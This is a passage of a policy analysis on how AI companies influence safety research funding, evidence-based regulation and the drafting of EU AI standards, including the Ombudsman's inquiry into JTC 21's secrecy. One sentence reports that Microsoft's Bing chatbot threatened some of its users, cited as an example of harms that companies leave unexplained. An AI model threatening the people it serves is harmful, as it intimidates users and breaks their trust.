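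*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the newest figures on the field as a whole. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of papers accepted at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race.

Much of the difference between 11% and 78% comes from the definitions. Silva told a language model to put each paper in a single category, and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. Safety meant preventing highly capable systems from misbehaving, being misused or escaping control. A paper on a hiring model that rejects Black applicants would therefore count as ethics, however safety researchers described it. The definitions explain less of the growth in the safety category.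 If conferences and funders adopt the same narrow definition, researchers who study discrimination may find it harder to get money labelled for safety.

Gnewuch and Ruas, unlike Silva, looked at who paid for the papers, and found that papers with different kinds of funder drew on much the same fields. The ten most cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funders and 72% in unfunded papers. But their categories are as broad as linguistics or information systems, so a study of cyberattacks and a study of chatbot addiction could easily fall into the same one.

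### Who wrote the calls and chose the grants

Grant programmes set research agendas through writing the call for proposals and choosing which proposals to fund. Companies have had very different roles in these decisions.

| Programme | Who wrote the call | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (2019) | US National Science Foundation, on a theme agreed with Amazon | National Science Foundation |
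| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| The Alignment Project (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |

Amazon and the National Science Foundation shared the cost of the $20 million fairness programme. Amazon did not help choose the winners, so it could not reward friendly researchers directly. It could still influence the topic, because its money was available for research on fairness and not on, say, working conditions in warehouses that use AI. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *Nature* in 2019 that letting a company use public peer review in this way weakened public research as a counterweight to industry.

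OpenAI had much more control over its $10 million grant programme, half of which was funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The call for proposals listed problems that OpenAI's safety team was working on, such as how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants. Academics who had moved into the subject because of the call could no longer rely on support from the team that had promoted it.

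The Alignment Project began with about £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI added money in early 2026 and said it had no role in selecting projects. Its contribution still helped expand alignment research relative to other subjects. This may be good for the public, and alignment is also the kind of safety research that companies already favour.

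None of the three programmes advertised a company right to block publication, but a company that supplies data can still affect what researchers can publish. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would not control what independent academics published about its effect on elections. The academics then waited more than a year for much of the data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given them left out about half of its American users. Some of the academics had to redo their work, although Facebook had not chosen their questions or vetoed their papers.

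### Whether the influence comes mostly at the start

Company funding influences research mainly through agenda-setting only if four conditions hold. Researchers must need what companies supply, and companies must supply it more readily for some topics than for others. Researchers must change their topics to get it, and companies must have little say in the research once the topic is chosen.

Researchers need companies for access to unreleased models, which nobody else can provide. They need companies less for money, because for every conference paper that acknowledges a company, five acknowledge only public or non-profit funders. Companies also prefer some topics over others, as OpenAI's call shows, though any funder with a limited budget has to favor some topics too.

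There is much less evidence that researchers change topics in response to company funding. A company may simply fund people who already study what it likes. Suppose it funds 20 projects on detecting cyberattacks, and 15 of the teams would have studied this anyway. The company changed the topic of only five teams, though its name appears on 20 papers. It may still have shifted the field toward this topic by helping the other 15 teams hire more students and publish more.

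Established scientists seem reluctant to change research topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. He found that it took a large amount of funding to get a scientist to change topics even slightly. If AI researchers are similar, company grants probably do more to expand existing work than to change what professors study. Students have invested less in any one topic, so a fellowship or the prospect of a job may influence them more.

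Companies may also fund a topic because the field already considers it important. Many independent researchers worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, and might study them without company money. The field's priorities are hard to separate from the companies' because the same people often help set both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from academics, AI developers, governments and civil society. One of the 14 members of its steering committee, Chris Meserole, heads the Frontier Model Forum, but the other 13 included prominent critics of the industry, such as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

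Companies have little say over research funded by ordinary grants once the questions are set, but they can still influence work that depends on access they provide. Evaluators inside AI companies have accepted limits on what they may publish, and the problems with Facebook's data arose after the academics had settled their questions. Companies can also intervene late in their own researchers' work. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. Such requests influence how researchers present their answers and, if repeated, perhaps which questions they ask.

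Grants therefore seem to matter mainly by influencing which questions researchers study, while access gives companies more influence over how researchers carry out and publish a study. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, which funders can identify. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so differences in what they were studying five years later would show how far the money had changed their questions.

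### Calls for evidence when companies help to produce it

Companies that influence which questions researchers study can later influence rules as a result. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies overwhelm American regulators with citations in public comments, but a company would not need to do this if it had already affected which studies exist.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that it is risky to demand strong evidence before regulating, because companies decide what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. Early in 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a full account of why. If governments wait for evidence that only companies can supply, companies can delay regulation by not supplying it.

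They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a rule about what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on some use. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register models or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost less. The distinction is useful, although a reporting duty can also be expensive for a small developer, and a company will want a say in what counts as an incident.

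One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note in which they wrote that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article "solely reflects the authors' personal views". Casper and colleagues considered the note inadequate because it did not name the companies.

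Better disclosure would have helped readers, but the ties do not show that the argument was wrong or that any company asked for it. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other 12 authors. They also say people who call for evidence-based policy often disagree with one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for example, doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to learn from. A government that acted on every speculative estimate could impose large costs for no benefit.

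Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued in *Science* in July 2025 that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance by encouraging tests before release and monitoring AI systems afterwards. Like Casper and colleagues, they wanted governments to ask for information about harms in everyday use, a subject on which Strauss and colleagues found few papers.

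## Safeguards and the stage at which each one acts

A duty to report harms limits companies' power to decide what regulators know. Most other safeguards aim at balance, transparency or independence. A process is balanced if no single interest can control the outcome. It is transparent if outsiders can see who took part, what they proposed and why the text changed. It is independent if the people who decide have no stake in the result.

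Balance, transparency and independence can each exist without the other two. If five company engineers, five trade unionists and five consumer advocates wrote a standard in secret, their committee would be balanced but not transparent, and it would not be independent because every member would represent a side. If 15 engineers from one company wrote the standard on a live video stream, the process would be transparent but neither balanced nor independent. Three retired judges who met privately and heard only from that company would be independent, but their process would be neither balanced nor transparent. The EU code of practice had independent chairs and published drafts, yet model providers got more of the chairs' time than anyone else.

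### Before a project is approved

The Commission consults the four Annex III organisations before it issues a standardisation request, which is early enough to affect which standards exist. The consultation costs little because EU grants cover most of these organisations' expenses. The request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. That clause may reflect the consultation, but the Commission could also have written it unprompted.

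None of the four categories focuses mainly on fundamental rights, although the AI Act is supposed to protect them. Galvagna recommended adding more categories and increasing the funding to match. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants each request assessed before the Commission issues it, according to its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer body ANEC asks for clearer requests, so that standard-setters follow political decisions instead of making them. For example, a request that set a maximum error rate would leave a committee much less to argue about than one that asked for "appropriate" accuracy.

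NIST's zero drafts, the early texts it offers to private standards bodies, also come before a formal committee starts work. Campaign groups can easily send NIST comments, but an open invitation doesn't produce balanced input. Businesses sent more of the comments in Tran and colleagues' sample than any other group. NIST also chooses the drafts' subjects. Researchers will at least be able to compare the zero draft with the adopted standard to see how much of the public's input remains.

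### Paying people to take part in drafting

The EU pays the Annex III organisations to take part in standards work. The table lists their average yearly grants, which cover all their standards work, not just AI, along with the European Commission's description of what each one does in JTC 21.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
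| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

The total is about €4.2 million, and the largest share (39%) goes to an organisation that represents businesses. Small firms often disagree with large AI developers, so this funding can still improve balance, but it does little for workers. If a full-time expert costs €90,000 a year (an invented figure), ETUC's grant would pay for four people to cover every subject it follows.

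The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that these organisations had become more active in technical committees as their funding grew, though this does not show that they had more influence. They still struggled with the length and cost of the work and with a lack of skills, and weak representation in national bodies reduced their effect. ECOS gets more than twice as much funding as ETUC but does less on AI, presumably because it spends the money on environmental standards. A government that wants a particular interest represented in JTC 21 may therefore have to pay for that work specifically. The Commission has done this in some cases, with grants to recruit experts from universities, small firms and societal groups.

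JTC 21's inclusiveness group costs much less. Small Business Standards and ETUC proposed it, and the committee set it up in January 2023. It meets monthly, has a few industry representatives among its active members, and publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. It surveyed members about whom they represented, their experience, their time commitments and their familiarity with fundamental rights, and used the results to propose ways of making the committee more inclusive. The results and proposals are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so the public can't check whether JTC 21 has adopted the proposals.

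### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission about JTC 21's secrecy while preparing its report *Bias baked in*. In the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said that members could see the minutes and the membership list, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. They added that anyone interested could join a national standards body and ask to take part. They also denied that the Commission was responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it.

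In May 2025 the Observatory formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was writing EN 18286. The Commission replied in August that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no document showing who the experts worked for. Yet several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN-CENELEC stores the minutes. If reading a document there does not count as holding it, officials can follow the whole debate while the public has no documents to request. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to review its answer, so this reasoning was never tested.

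Under CEN-CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Its code of conduct also forbids participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without that person's consent. An expert who noticed that seven supporters of a clause shared an employer could therefore describe their argument in public but might not be free to mention the employer. The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

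The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules similar to those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. Under its proposal:

- the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations;
- consultants would declare their interests and name their clients;
- minutes and working documents would become public;
- the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented.

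The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21 members and their affiliations. She found it difficult to reconcile the Commission's denial of responsibility with the Court of Justice's demand for "detailed monitoring".

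In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but it defended the secrecy. It argued that drafts and minutes were not yet part of EU law, and that it had to refuse access to preparatory papers because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. That concern is reasonable for drafts, since national bodies sell the finished standards and might lose customers if drafts were free. It is much less convincing for minutes or a list of employers, because neither could replace a standard.

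The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs, which is a good reason not to copy it. But a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anybody, and the French, British and Dutch mirror committees already publish their membership. Disclosure would also help a convenor judge whether seven people who agree all work for the same company. It would reveal less about consultants unless they also had to name their clients.

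In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. The Court had overturned a 2021 decision that upheld the Commission's refusal to release standards (Euronews, 2024). But it ruled only on finished standards and took no position on whether the public interest might also require the disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

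She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions for doing so, which the Commission is not obliged to follow.

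The Commission writes the standardisation requests and gives CEN and CENELEC grants, so it could try to make either conditional on publishing affiliations. But CEN and CENELEC could refuse a request on those terms, and the Commission would have few other bodies to send it to.

The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. It also came too late to affect EN 18286, the standard that Working Group 2 was drafting when the Observatory asked for the group's minutes. The group agreed on its draft three months after the complaint, and the standard had already carried the presumption of conformity for six weeks when the decision came. More openness could still affect the other AI standards, most of which were unfinished.

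### Checks on the finished text

The Commission's assessment is the safeguard with the best evidence behind it. Its officials' objections helped keep ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the standard for quality management. In late 2025 officials also reviewed the draft cybersecurity standard and listed the improvements it needed to qualify for citation, after which the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC. Such reviews are a small burden compared with a standard that fails at the end. ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* calls for a permanent team in the Commission to assess standards in every field, with legal, technical, consumer, accessibility and social expertise.

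Officials can only compare a standard with the law, so this safeguard is strongest where the law is specific. The AI Act defines risk, which made ISO's definition easy to reject. The Act does not say how accurate a hiring tool must be, so officials have much less basis for rejecting a standard that sets a low threshold or none. A clause worded to suit one company's product might also pass if it fits the Act. If the Commission wrote common specifications instead, companies could lobby it directly. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium argues in *Common Specifications* that these need clearer safeguards of their own.

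Formal objections come later still, after the Commission has approved a standard. A consumer group has to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to object, and the Commission then rules on the objection to the standard it approved. The procedure requires almost no resources until somebody uses it, and the threat of an objection may make the Commission more careful. Even industry seems to find the procedure clumsy, since Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, wants it to run more smoothly. The first AI Act standard has been in force for less than two months, which is too short to judge whether objections will matter.

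### Safeguards for company-funded research

Researchers who take company money can disclose it, and can insist on a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. Disclosure takes little effort, but it helps readers decide how far to trust a study only if it is more specific than the note Bommasani and his co-authors added to their article. A right to publish protects unfavourable results, although the company may want something in return, such as a narrower topic. This right would not have helped the academics who received incomplete data from Facebook.

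Both rules mostly protect the answers researchers report, whereas grants seem to matter mainly by influencing which questions they choose. Medicine has a safeguard that acts somewhat earlier. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials publicly before enrolling patients. If AI researchers did the same, readers could tell when a team had planned to compare a chatbot with doctors but reported only a comparison with web search, though the register still couldn't list studies that nobody proposed.

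When an independent body chooses the projects, as the National Science Foundation did for Amazon's fairness programme, the company can still pick a convenient theme. Public funding for neglected topics addresses that problem most directly but costs the most. Given Myers's findings, the money would probably achieve more through student fellowships than through small grants to established professors.

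### Objections to openness and balance

Opening a meeting to the public may move the bargaining elsewhere. If JTC 21 published its minutes, experts from three companies could agree on a clause by phone the day before and say little at the meeting. The minutes would then give outsiders a false picture of how the committee reached its decision.

*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, examined Omnibus I, a recent EU law outside AI that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains. Kergueno and colleagues found that the Commission relied on a few closed-door consultations in which large companies and those linked to US interests were over-represented, although its own guidelines call for broad and open consultation. The Ombudsman did find maladministration this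 time. According to the report, the Commission's planned new rules would still let a single Commissioner grant exemptions from consultation, and would set no requirements for transparency or balance in targeted meetings.

This case shows that rules for formal consultations are easy to avoid if informal ones have no rules. It does not show that openness caused the bargaining to move into private consultations, because those might have been private anyway. Kergueno and colleagues could study the lobbying partly because EU legislators keep records of their meetings. A register of contacts between companies, editors and convenors would similarly make it harder to settle a clause privately, though it would add paperwork and some people would ignore it.

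Another objection is that balance slows urgent work. CEN and CENELEC's boards cited the need for speed when they asked for a small drafting group in October 2025. The leaders of several AI standards wanted the boards to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). Waiting for everybody to agree does leave people unprotected in the meantime. But the first AI Act standard to be finished came from a group that a small-business organisation convened, with ANEC involved from the start. This is weak evidence that balance need not slow the work, because it is only one standard and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had delayed it.

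If the Commission is right that JTC 21's delays come largely from a shortage of expertise, paying for more experts from universities and consumer groups could make the work faster and more balanced. A revised Standardisation Regulation could provide for this. The Commission planned to propose one by the end of September 2026, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, an article from KAN, a German body that follows workplace safety standards. The European Commission (2025) promised that the revision would make standard-setting faster and more inclusive, "especially for SMEs and startups". Including more of these businesses would not necessarily give workers or consumers a larger say.

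Seats also change little if the people who hold them lack time or expertise. Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed described serious barriers to civil society participation, including the hours required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. Few people at her workshop for civil society groups felt confident enough to contribute actively, because they knew too little about European standards and AI. She proposed a central hub to support such groups, and more grants for individual experts. AFNOR, the French standards body, has since begun developing training for current and future JTC 21 members, partly with EU money.

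Galvagna doubted that more participation would be enough, because even a well-staffed consumer group has no more authority than a company to decide how many wrongful rejections the law allows. She suggested that a public benchmarking institute could take up the questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The institute could decide what error rate is acceptable in a hiring tool, and the committee could go back to working out how to measure it.
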